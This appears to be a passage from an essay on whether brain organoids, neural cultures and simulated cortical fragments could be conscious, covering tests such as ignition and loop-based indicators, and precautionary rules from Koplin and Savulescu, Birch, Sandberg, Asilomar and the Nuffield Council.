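The reply conflates two reasons why a past might matter, one of which concerns evidence. Owen and colleagues point out that unresponsive patients, unlike organoids, used to talk and act deliberately. So a doctor knows that the patient's brain could once support consciousness, and only has to find out whether it still does. We don't know that an organoid has ever been able to support consciousness. This is a good reason to be less confident that organoids are conscious, but it doesn't show that an organoid needs a past to be conscious.

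The other reason is that a brain may need years of input and output to form the right connections. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much it needs. Lavazza says it is an open question whether networks can mature without input and output, and cites cortical organoids that after two and a half months resembled fetal cortex at 19 to 24 weeks. Those comparisons looked at gene activity and cell types, so they don't show whether the circuits for experience have formed.

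If past experience matters only because it forms the right connections, then other ways of forming them should work as well. Someone who accepts only this causal reason should expect an exact physical duplicate of a dreaming woman's brain, with the same blood supply and chemistry but no past, to dream too. Someone who denies this must think that two identical brains in identical conditions can differ in experience because of what happened years ago. History can make such a difference where people have agreed that it should, which is why a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, but whether someone has a toothache doesn't depend on an agreement.

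The developmental reply therefore works well against today's organoids, which grew without interacting with an environment, but poorly against any fragment that copies the mature wiring of an animal that did interact with one.

### Machines with loops

It is much easier to show that a loop is not sufficient, since even a thermostat has one. So does a toy car with a light sensor on each side, each wired to the motor of the opposite wheel. When the light is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the car swings left, which changes what it senses and therefore how it moves next. The car has a body, a position in space and a simple kind of steering, with only two wires connecting its sensors to its motors.

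Playing a game doesn't strengthen the case for consciousness either. A program that moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it would return nearly every ball in simple Pong, far more than DishBrain's cultures did. Learning from success and failure, at least in its simplest form, also adds no support, because a program can do it with a small table of numbers.

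A defender could reply that a loop is sufficient if it runs through living neurons, which these machines lack. But the severed rat spinal cord that learns to avoid shocks is also living tissue in a loop, and few people suspect it of feeling anything. Integrated information theory may allow that the cord and even the thermostat have some slight experience, but that experience would come from how their parts are connected, not from the loop.

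A loop that gives some reason to suspect experience must therefore include something more. Two proposals try to specify what it is.

### Open-ended learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka looked for a single ability whose presence shows that an animal is conscious, and proposed unlimited associative learning. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, present it as a marker of sentience, which they take to include sensations such as pain and hunger.

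Ordinary associative learning links one event with another, as when a dog salivates at a bell. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features of the unlimited kind:

- The animal can learn about a compound stimulus, such as a buzzing thing with black and yellow stripes, and not only about a single feature.
- It can learn about stimuli that are new to it and that trigger no reflex.
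- It can build chains. If a sound predicts food and a light then predicts the sound, the light becomes attractive too. This is second-order conditioning.
- It can connect two events with a gap between them, which psychologists call trace conditioning.
- It can quickly change the value that it gives to a stimulus or an action when circumstances change.

The argument for treating unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness has two steps. Birch and colleagues list eight capacities that they expect most researchers to accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. These include binding features into objects, selective attention, sharing information widely within the brain, and distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. They then argue that an animal needs all eight for unlimited associative learning. For instance, to learn what its actions lead to,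 it has to separate the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway.

DishBrain's cultures fall far short of this. They arguably have the second feature, because the electrical pulses were new to the neurons. The pulses carried the ball's height and distance together, but nobody tested whether the neurons learned about the combination or only responded to each part. The team didn't test for chains of associations or for learning across a delay, and nobody knows how to change a stimulus's value for a culture. The cortical slices did link flashes separated by a delay, so neural tissue in a dish may be able to acquire some of these features one at a time.

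Failing the test doesn't prove that a culture is unconscious. Birch and colleagues say that unlimited associative learning can identify conscious animals but not unconscious ones. The standard is demanding because people can learn simple associations without being aware of them. According to a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, the evidence includes experiments in which people learned to fear images they did not consciously see.

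Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that octopuses, honey bees, fruit flies and most vertebrates have unlimited associative learning, but that nematode worms and sea slugs don't. A nematode has a living body to regulate, a closed loop with its surroundings and some capacity to learn. If the conjecture is right, full embodiment and simple learning are not enough to meet their proposed marker of consciousness.

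Laboratory systems may need a separate standard. Birch and colleagues apply their marker only to organisms that evolved, and accept that people might build a machine that learns in this open-ended way but has few of the eight capacities. A culture is alive, but engineers choose its inputs, outputs and feedback. If a later system passed all five tests, someone would still have to check that the encoder wasn't combining the features and the software wasn't bridging the gaps.

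### Agency and a model of one's own effects

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues start from theories of consciousness instead of animal learning. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) explains the general method, which is to derive indicators from neuroscientific theories and use them to adjust how likely it seems that a particular system is conscious. An indicator is neither necessary for consciousness nor proof of it. Two of the indicators concern loops.

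A system meets the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and chooses outputs so as to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly to competing goals. A thermostat doesn't meet it because it never learns. Competing goals are emphasised because pleasant and unpleasant feelings might provide a common scale for comparing them, for example when a thirsty animal near a predator has to weigh water against safety.

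DishBrain's cultures satisfy part of this. Their output affected their input, and they probably learned from feedback to hit the ball more often. But the programmers set the goal, and there was only one. The cultures never had to give up one thing to get another, so they had no use for a common scale for comparing options, and their learning is poor evidence of good and bad feelings.

A system meets the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. When a woman turns her head, the image on her retina shifts, but the room doesn't seem to move because her brain accounts for the movement. Playing Pong doesn't require such a model. A culture can improve if certain pulses come to trigger certain paddle movements, even if nothing in it represents how those movements will change the next pulses.

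Researchers could test for such a model directly. In some trials the stimulation would shift because the culture moved the paddle, and in others the software would produce the same shift by moving the ball. A culture that took its own movements into account should respond differently to the two. But the difference might be an after-effect of the firing that moved the paddle, so the researchers would then reverse the paddle's controls. If the culture had learned a model, its response to its own movements should at first resemble its response to unexpected events, then return to normal with practice.

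Butlin, Long and colleagues define both indicators by what happens inside the system, and they count virtual bodies. They do so because they assume, for the sake of argument, that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and a system could perform the same computation even if its output had no effect on its surroundings. A system could therefore meet the embodiment indicator without being connected to anything, as long as it still had the model and used it.

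### Feeding a recording to an identical copy

The introductory replay test, in which a copy of the simulated patch of cortex receives a recording of the original's inputs, separates what happens inside a fragment from the loop around it. Suppose the patch has synapses that can change and plays Pong for ten minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom's notation describes the patch, and two more equations describe the game:

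x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))
e(t+1) = h(e(t), O(t)),  I(t) = k(e(t))

Here x is the state of the patch, including the strength of every synapse, and e is the state of the game. The patch's output O moves the paddle, and the game determines the patch's next input I. The recording of I also includes the random background spikes.

The copy receives the recording with no game running. At the start, the copy's state x′ equals x. If the two are equal at any step t, they are equal at the next one too:

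x′(t+1) = f(I(t), x′(t)) = f(I(t), x(t)) = x(t+1)

So the original and the copy match at every step. When the original's "up" neurons fire, its paddle rises and the pulses move to a different group of neurons. The same neurons fire in the copy and the pulses move in the same way, though there is no paddle. The copy's synapses also change as if it were learning the game.

Thompson and Cosmelli argue that identical inputs would not keep two brains in identical states, because brains are noisy and small differences grow. This is true of living tissue but not of a program that repeats every calculation exactly. The main views have the following implications for the copy.

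| View | Does the copy have whatever experience the original has? |
|---|---|
| Recurrent-processing, workspace and higher-order theories | Yes: the internal signals and the rules that produce them are the same |
| Sensorimotor theory, if readiness to act is enough | Yes, much as a dreamer has experiences |
| Sensorimotor theory, if experience requires actual engagement | No |
| Enactive and other biological accounts | The original has none, because nothing in it is alive |
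| Integrated information theory | Both have almost none on an ordinary computer |
| The view that output must be able to change input | No |

Only two of these views treat the runs differently. The one that requires actual engagement also has trouble explaining dreams, so the best defence of the loop is the view in the last row. On that view, the runs differ because, if the firing had been different, the later inputs would have changed only in the original run.

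This is easily confused with another claim about what would have happened. Many functionalists think that a system performs a computation only if it would have responded appropriately to other inputs. The copy meets this condition, because its neurons would have fired differently, by the same rule f, if someone had fed it a different recording. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, make this point with the example of glasses that make everything look green. The glasses limit what reaches the brain but leave its computation intact.

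Replaying the activity of every neuron is a much more drastic step. Gidon and colleagues simulated five neurons with two inputs. A green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, whereas red or blue made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and then attached a simulated device that held each neuron's voltage to the recording. Under red light, the device supplied whatever current was missing, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. The network could now produce only the recorded pattern, so it no longer performed its original computation.

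When they showed it green light again, the device had nothing to correct and supplied no current, so the neurons drove one another just as they had without it. A functionalist who thinks a computation depends partly on what would have happened under other conditions must say that the device altered the computation, and perhaps the experience, even though it supplied no current. Gidon and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for the idea that computation produces consciousness.

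The same device poses a problem for the view that the loop matters. Suppose the original patch plays Pong with a live ball, and a monitor is added that would force the ball back onto its recorded path if it strayed. The patch plays exactly as before, so the monitor never acts. But the patch's output can no longer change its later input, because the monitor would cancel any change. Anyone who thinks experience requires the power to change later input must say that a monitor outside the patch ended its experience without ever acting.

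A defender could accept this. Someone in a locked room isn't free to leave, even if they never try the door, because freedom depends on what would happen if they did. Perhaps experience also depends on what would happen in situations that never arise. But being unfree in this way needn't feel like anything, and a person can be locked in without noticing. It is much harder to believe that someone's pain could stop because of a lock they never touched. This is a good reason to reject the constitutive role for a loop with the outside world, though it isn't proof.

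The difficulty is milder for the functionalist, because the device that Gidon and colleagues describe acts on the system that is supposed to have the experience, by changing what its neurons can do. The monitor changes only what the ball can do. Still, anyone who denies that an idle device can ever affect experience has to explain why replaying every neuron's activity would not preserve experience.

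In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording a person's brain activity while they see green and replaying it into the same neurons, then blocking all the synapses, then cutting the brain into pieces and scattering them. The firing is the same throughout, so if firing is all that matters, the scattered neurons should still produce the experience of green. Integrated information theory avoids this conclusion because it implies that the experience ends as soon as the replay begins, when the neurons no longer affect one another. Workspace and recurrent-processing theories can avoid it too, but only by adding that the signals must cause one another.

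That addition is reasonable. The simulated copy's neurons still cause one another's firing, since the recording replaces only the input from outside. So the views that best explain why scattered neurons wouldn't be conscious treat the two runs of Pong alike, provided they allow that a program can have experiences.

The same holds for bad experiences. If the burst of noise after a miss is unpleasant for the original, it is also unpleasant for the copy, which receives the same burst at the same moment but could not have avoided it by playing better. Disconnecting a simulated fragment from its game would then not improve its welfare if the stimulation continued.

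## Tests and precautions for tissue and for simulated fragments

Disconnecting a fragment from its game may not protect it, so researchers need tests that could show whether it experiences anything, and rules for how to treat it while the tests are inconclusive.

### Testing tissue that cannot report

In November 2026, the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed an experimental framework in *Neuron* for testing organoids for consciousness. According to Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, Melloni doesn't think current organoids are conscious, but considers conscious organoids conceivable because the technology is developing so fast, and wants researchers to work out the tests now.

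Dehaene is a leading proponent of global workspace theory, from which an experimenter can fairly easily work out what to look for. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long fibres that amplifies one selected representation, sustains it and shares it across the cortex. One sign that this has happened is ignition. As a stimulus gets stronger, the brain's response grows gradually until the stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, when activity suddenly increases, spreads and outlasts the stimulus.

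To look for ignition in an organoid, an experimenter could deliver pulses of increasing strength through a multielectrode array. Near the threshold, identical pulses should sometimes produce a brief local response and sometimes a large, lasting one. If the response only grew smoothly with the strength of the pulse, that would count against ignition. A very simple model shows the difference:

r(t+1) = 1 if w r(t) + I(t) > 1, and 0 otherwise

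Here r is 1 when a group of neurons is active, I is the stimulus, and w is how strongly the group excites itself. A stimulus of 0.9 does nothing, but 1.1 switches the group on. When the stimulus ends, the group stays active if w is 1.2, because 1.2 is greater than 1, but falls silent if w is 0.8.

A program with one variable can ignite, and flat cultures come close, since a single pulse can set off a burst that sweeps through the whole network. Ignition alone is therefore weak evidence of consciousness. A better test would check whether the spreading activity carries particular information. The experimenter could deliver two patterns of pulses, equal in strength, and try to tell from distant electrodes a few hundred milliseconds later which pattern the tissue had received. If every burst looked the same, the activity would be spreading through the tissue without carrying information about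 which pattern had set it off.

Dehaene's group has also developed a test for consciousness in patients who can't respond. The patient hears groups of five tones, usually four identical ones followed by a different fifth. The different tone produces an early brain response even in many unconscious patients. After many such groups, the experimenter plays five identical tones, which breaks the pattern even though no single tone is odd. This break produces a late, widespread brain response mostly in conscious patients.

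With an organoid, pulses at two electrodes could replace the tones. A response to the odd pulse would mean little, because neurons that have just fired four times may respond less than rested neurons at the other electrode. A response to the broken pattern would be more interesting, since the tissue would have to retain something about earlier groups of pulses. But cortical slices have learned the delay between two flashes, which suggests that tissue can pick up regularities without anything like a workspace. Failing the test would not show that an organoid is unconscious, since some conscious patients fail it.

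### Which tests need a loop

None of these tests needs a closed loop, and neither does the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the response to a pulse is. The tests of avoidance, trade-offs and a system's model of its own effects do need one, because the fragment's activity has to affect what happens next.

| Test | Closed loop needed? | On a simulated fragment |
|---|---|---|
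| Ignition that carries specific information | No | Possible, with access to every neuron |
| Response to a broken pattern | No | Possible, if the model can retain the pattern |
| Complexity of the response to a pulse | No | Possible, without the risk of a seizure in a patient |
| Avoiding noise after the regions swap roles | Yes | Possible, and repeatable from the same state |
| Accepting noise in return for something else | Yes | Possible, but a simple program can pass |
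| Distinguishing its own effects from outside events | Yes | Possible, but a program can include such a model by design |

Researchers can look for signs of experience before they connect a fragment to a game. This order makes sense because the closed-loop tests most relevant to suffering involve stimulation that might cause it.

Every test in the table could run on a simulation, but a pass would be harder to interpret because, as with realistic rhythms, a modeller may have adjusted the synapses until ignition appeared. To prevent this, the team could finalise the model before someone else chooses the tests. Even then, a pass would matter only to people who think a program could be conscious. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) discusses a recent *Nature* article in which Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argue that we should assume by default that silicon-based AI is not conscious.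 Fleming objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it covers any capacity cognitive science could measure in a machine. If everything measurable counts as intelligence and intelligence is separate from consciousness, no result in the table could be evidence that a simulated fragment is conscious.

### Limits that begin at 20 weeks

*Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (Koplin and Savulescu, 2020) proposes limits that become stricter as organoids develop. By some estimates, a human fetus becomes conscious at about 25 weeks and begins to feel pain at about 30, but Koplin and Savulescu think sentience at 20 weeks can't be ruled out. They would therefore treat an organoid like other human tissue until its structure resembles that of a fetal brain at 20 weeks, and as possibly conscious after that.

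They don't want to ban research on possibly conscious organoids. Absolute prohibitions on harm usually protect persons, who have capacities such as self-awareness and rational choice, and research on mice is legal although mice are conscious. They instead adapt rules from animal research:

- The expected benefits must outweigh the possible harm to the organoids.
- Researchers must use tissue that cannot be conscious if it would answer the question.
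- They must use as few organoids as possible, with no more capacity to suffer than the research needs.
- They must keep harm to a minimum, for instance with anaesthetic, and must not cause severe long-term suffering unless it is necessary for something critically important.

Further limits apply to mature organoids that can interact with an environment. Koplin and Savulescu think sophisticated networks probably need both input and output to develop, so connecting an organoid to a robot or an animal's brain could give it new abilities and new needs. Researchers would have to screen it for these abilities and meet those needs where possible, perhaps even with social contact. Such a connection could also help an organoid that is already conscious, which Koplin and Savulescu suggest might suffer from sensory deprivation.

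The main difficulty is deciding when an organoid has reached 20 weeks. The young organoids that Lavazza cites had reached roughly that stage in gene activity and cell types, but no organoid resembles a 20-week fetal brain in overall structure. Koplin and Savulescu are referring to structure, and in 2020 they thought existing organoids raised no concern. A committee that used gene activity instead would already be restricting many experiments.

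If the threshold is too early, researchers lose time and may instead use more animals, which are much more likely to suffer. If it is too late, or if sentience doesn't depend on developmental stage, laboratories will treat sentient tissue as if it couldn't feel anything. An organoid of a deep brain region might become sentient earlier than a cortical one, so a single age limit could come too late for it.

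### A rule about brainstems

Birch's proposal depends on what the tissue does. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate when the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people design precautions. An organoid becomes a candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, which could be artificial, that registers and ranks its needs, regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Society could then ban the creation of such organoids, at least for a time, or require ethical review that weighs the harm against the benefits, as it does for animals.

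The rule is meant to appeal to researchers who disagree about where in the brain sentience arises. Some think the brainstem produces basic feelings by itself, while others think the cortex does so but needs the brainstem to keep it awake. Both groups can accept that cortex with a working brainstem deserves caution. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) describes two neuroscientists' argument for the brainstem view. Stimulating someone's cortex with an electrode can produce sensations of light or sound, but hardly ever pain. This is some reason to doubt that isolated cortex could feel pain, though pain might depend on a pattern across many areas that stimulating one point can't reproduce.

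If cortex can be sentient without a brainstem, researchers could mistreat any number of cortical organoids without triggering Birch's rule. Integrated information theory allows for this, as does the idea that electrical or chemical stimulation could wake an isolated hemisphere. The rule could also be too strict. If a brainstem can regulate arousal without producing any feeling, researchers would face reviews or a ban when they use tissue that could help them study disorders of sleep and breathing. Unlike an age limit, though, the rule depends on a step that researchers can recognise before they take it.

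### Assuming that a copy has what the original has

In 2014, Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Bostrom, proposed a rule for simulations. Under it, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the system it copies, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a living one, including pain relief, which programmers could provide by blocking the output of its pain system. Researchers can drop the assumption for a particular property when there is good reason to think it is missing. For example, an emulated mouse that doesn't respond to any stimulus clearly differs from a normal mouse.

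The closest rule for tissue is in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that researchers treat organoids as conscious where treating them as unconscious might harm them. One advantage is that researchers can ask what kinds of experience an organoid could have instead of arguing about whether it has any. An organoid that could see but not suffer would need few precautions. The weakness is that the rule requires only a possible harm, which is a very low bar. Croxford and Bayne would reject it because they require reasonable suspicion.

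Sandberg's principle gives more guidance because it bases the level of protection on the original. If no program can feel anything, researchers who follow it will anaesthetise emulations needlessly. This would take little effort for a fly but could be a heavy burden for an emulated mouse if every run needed a veterinarian's approval. Some researchers might go back to living mice, which would be the worst result for welfare. The principle could also provide too little protection. A faulty emulation might be in constant distress that a healthy mouse would never feel, so the original's normal life is a poor guide to what can go wrong in the copy.

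The default that Seth, Block and Tononi recommend for AI would, if people extended it to simulated fragments, require no precautions at all. If it is correct, it saves researchers the trouble. If it is wrong, the harm could be very large, because simulations are so easy to repeat. In the simplest calculation,

expected harm = p × h × n

where p is the probability that the simulation is sentient, h is the suffering in one run if it is, and n is the number of runs. If p is one in 100,000, a single run hardly matters. A million runs have the same expected harm as ten runs of a system that is certainly sentient. Nobody knows p to within a factor of a thousand, so the formula can't determine how much to spend on precautions. It does show why a precaution that costs almost nothing per run may be worth taking even when sentience is very unlikely.

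### What official bodies have done

Few binding rules apply to organoids in a dish. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, updated in 2021, require scientists only to report such work, however complex the organoid, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). The society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. The US National Academies also published a report in 2021 on organoids, cell transplants and chimeras, which Heidt describes in *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*. The Academies produce such reports only when someone pays for them.

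The Asilomar meeting took place in California in November 2025, at the conference centre where scientists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. Participants included scientists, ethicists, lawyers, journalists and patient advocates. They considered current organoids unlikely to be sentient, but noted that some contain more neurons than a honeybee's brain and that researchers increasingly recognise bees as potentially sentient. They used this comparison to argue for monitoring organoids as they grow, although comparing neuron numbers proves little because a bee's neurons form a working brain.

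They suggested comparing organoids with animals whose capacities are known, and tracking sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. They also wanted ethical review to be mandatory for certain combinations of size, complexity and function. Oscillations are the weakest of these indicators, because those in the 2019 organoids showed little about experience.

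The meeting agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public and forward-looking guidance, but it didn't set any thresholds. Most working groups preferred light-touch guidance to regulation. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report recommends a process of two to three years to draft guidelines on topics such as transplanted animals, donors' consent and misuse. It leaves the question of when an organoid might matter for its own sake mainly to a parallel academic discussion. This will let the other guidelines appear sooner, but laboratories could lack a trigger for review when they need one.

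In Britain, the Human Tissue Act doesn't cover organoids because it excludes material that researchers create from human cells outside the body. *Neural organoids*, a report the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published in May 2026, concludes that it would be premature to extend the law to them. The report proposes a framework for identifying sentience candidates, and identifying one could trigger additional mandatory review. A closed loop, in which a computer connection lets the tissue interact with an environment, is among the factors that might make an organoid a candidate. The council also treats biological complexity and the aims of the research as possible reasons for closer scrutiny.

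The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also recommends that British institutions log every project that uses neural organoids, so that someone can keep a central record. Nobody currently knows how much of this work takes place. Customers who rent organoids online from the Swiss company FinalSpark don't have to disclose how they will use them.

In October 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced an alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientific societies that will write guidance for British researchers. One likely aim is a shared understanding of what sentience means for organoids, according to the council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). The British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026) expects the guidance to cover ways of monitoring research as well.

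None of these efforts covers a simulated fragment on its own. The guidelines and reports concern stem cells, the tissue that grows from them, or animals that receive it. The British alliance will consider "computational technologies", but only those that researchers combine with organoids. Britain's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) says that organoid research comes within its remit if it involves people or their tissue. A simulation involves neither unless it uses someone's data. A simulated slice of cortex would therefore receive some attention if it were connected to an organoid, but none if it were connected only to a virtual paddle.

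Flat cultures are a borderline case. The Nuffield Council discusses DishBrain as an early biocomputing system, but defines organoids as three-dimensional tissue that organises itself. It would help if the alliance said whether a flat layer of a million neurons that plays a game is covered.

### A simulated slice that is about to play Pong

Suppose a team wants to teach the simulated patch of cortex from the introductory example to play Pong. It has added a rule that lets the synapses change and plans to use DishBrain's burst of noise to signal failure. The team wants to leave the simulation running overnight on fast hardware.

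The length of the run matters, especially when the simulation runs faster than real time. At twenty times real-time speed, an eight-hour overnight run covers 160 hours of model time, nearly a week. If the patch missed as often as DishBrain's cultures did, it would receive noise for about 36 of those hours before anyone came back to work.

Koplin and Savulescu's limits are hard to apply because the patch has no developmental age. It copies mature cortex, which is well past 20 weeks of development, but it covers only a square millimetre. They recommend erring on the side of generosity, which would put the patch in the possibly conscious group. The team would then have to explain what it could learn from the patch that it couldn't learn from a less brain-like network. It could find mistakes in the paddle and the scoring with a network of a hundred neurons, and use the patch only once the game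 worked. It would count runs instead of organoids. The stricter limits for mature organoids that interact with an environment probably wouldn't apply, because such a small patch is unlikely to develop advanced abilities, but the team could still check for unexpected ones.

Under Birch's rule, connecting the paddle would not make the patch a candidate, because its background stimulation keeps it active but doesn't register needs or produce sleep and waking. The patch could become a candidate if the team later added the energy counter and let it control the background stimulation, so that the patch became less active when energy was low and slept to recover. This would fit the description of an artificial brainstem that ranks needs and regulates arousal, but it might take only a dozen lines of code, and it is doubtful that so little code would count as a working brainstem. A team that follows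 the rule should still seek review before adding the counter, even if it didn't need review before connecting the paddle.

Sandberg's principle applies directly to simulations, but the team has to choose the right original to compare the simulation with. The fairest comparison for the patch is a small piece of living cortex, cut off from the rest of the brain and kept active by artificial stimulation. The team would owe the patch whatever it would owe that tissue, though people disagree about what that is. It need not treat the patch like an animal, because the patch isn't a copy of one. The principle also requires less here because the patch uses very simple neurons and average connection probabilities, so it is hardly an emulation of any particular piece of cortex.

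| Rule | What it would require before the loop is closed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Koplin and Savulescu | A justification, a simpler network first, few runs, the mildest workable signal and no prolonged noise | Inference from a rule for organoids |
| Birch | Nothing for the paddle; review before adding anything like a brainstem | Inference from a rule for organoids |
| Sandberg | The same care as for a living slice under the same stimulation | Direct, if the patch counts as an emulation |
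| Niikawa and colleagues | An assumption of consciousness where harm is possible, and a judgement about what the noise could feel like | Inference from a rule for organoids |
| Seth, Block and Tononi | Nothing | Inference from a default for AI |
| Asilomar proposals | A comparison with simple animals, and review if an agreed trigger is met | Inference from proposals for organoids |
| Nuffield Council | An entry in the institution's records, and perhaps closer scrutiny because of the loop | Inference from recommendations for organoids |

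The rules differ on whether the patch needs protection, but the precautions they suggest would be easy for this project to take. The team could begin with neutral feedback, sending regular pulses to one group of neurons after a hit and to another group after a miss, with the same strength, number and length of pulses each time. It could swap the groups from run to run so that neither pattern always meant failure. Nobody can be sure that these pulses are neutral for the patch, but they avoid the unpredictability that Milford and colleagues suggest might feel bad, and they are weaker and shorter than the noise.

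The patch may learn less from neutral feedback, or not at all. That would be a useful result, because DishBrain's experiments never separated the effect of unpredictability from the effects of the other differences between its signals. If neutral feedback failed, the team could change one feature at a time and stop when learning appeared, instead of starting with the harshest version. Someone outside the team would have to accept the reason for each change before it was made.

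Each run should have a limit in model time, with a separate limit for the noise, and the software can enforce both overnight. It could also pause the run if activity continued long after the noise ended, if ignition began to carry specific information to distant neurons, or if the patch started giving up something it reliably worked for in order to avoid the noise. None of these would prove that the patch was suffering, and a simple program could show any of them. But the programmers can save the patch's state and resume later, so a false alarm would only delay the work, whereas a living culture would keep changing while they decided what to do.

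The same limits should apply when the team replays the recorded inputs to a copy. A rule that covers only closed-loop runs, in which outputs affect later inputs, would require no precautions for the replay.
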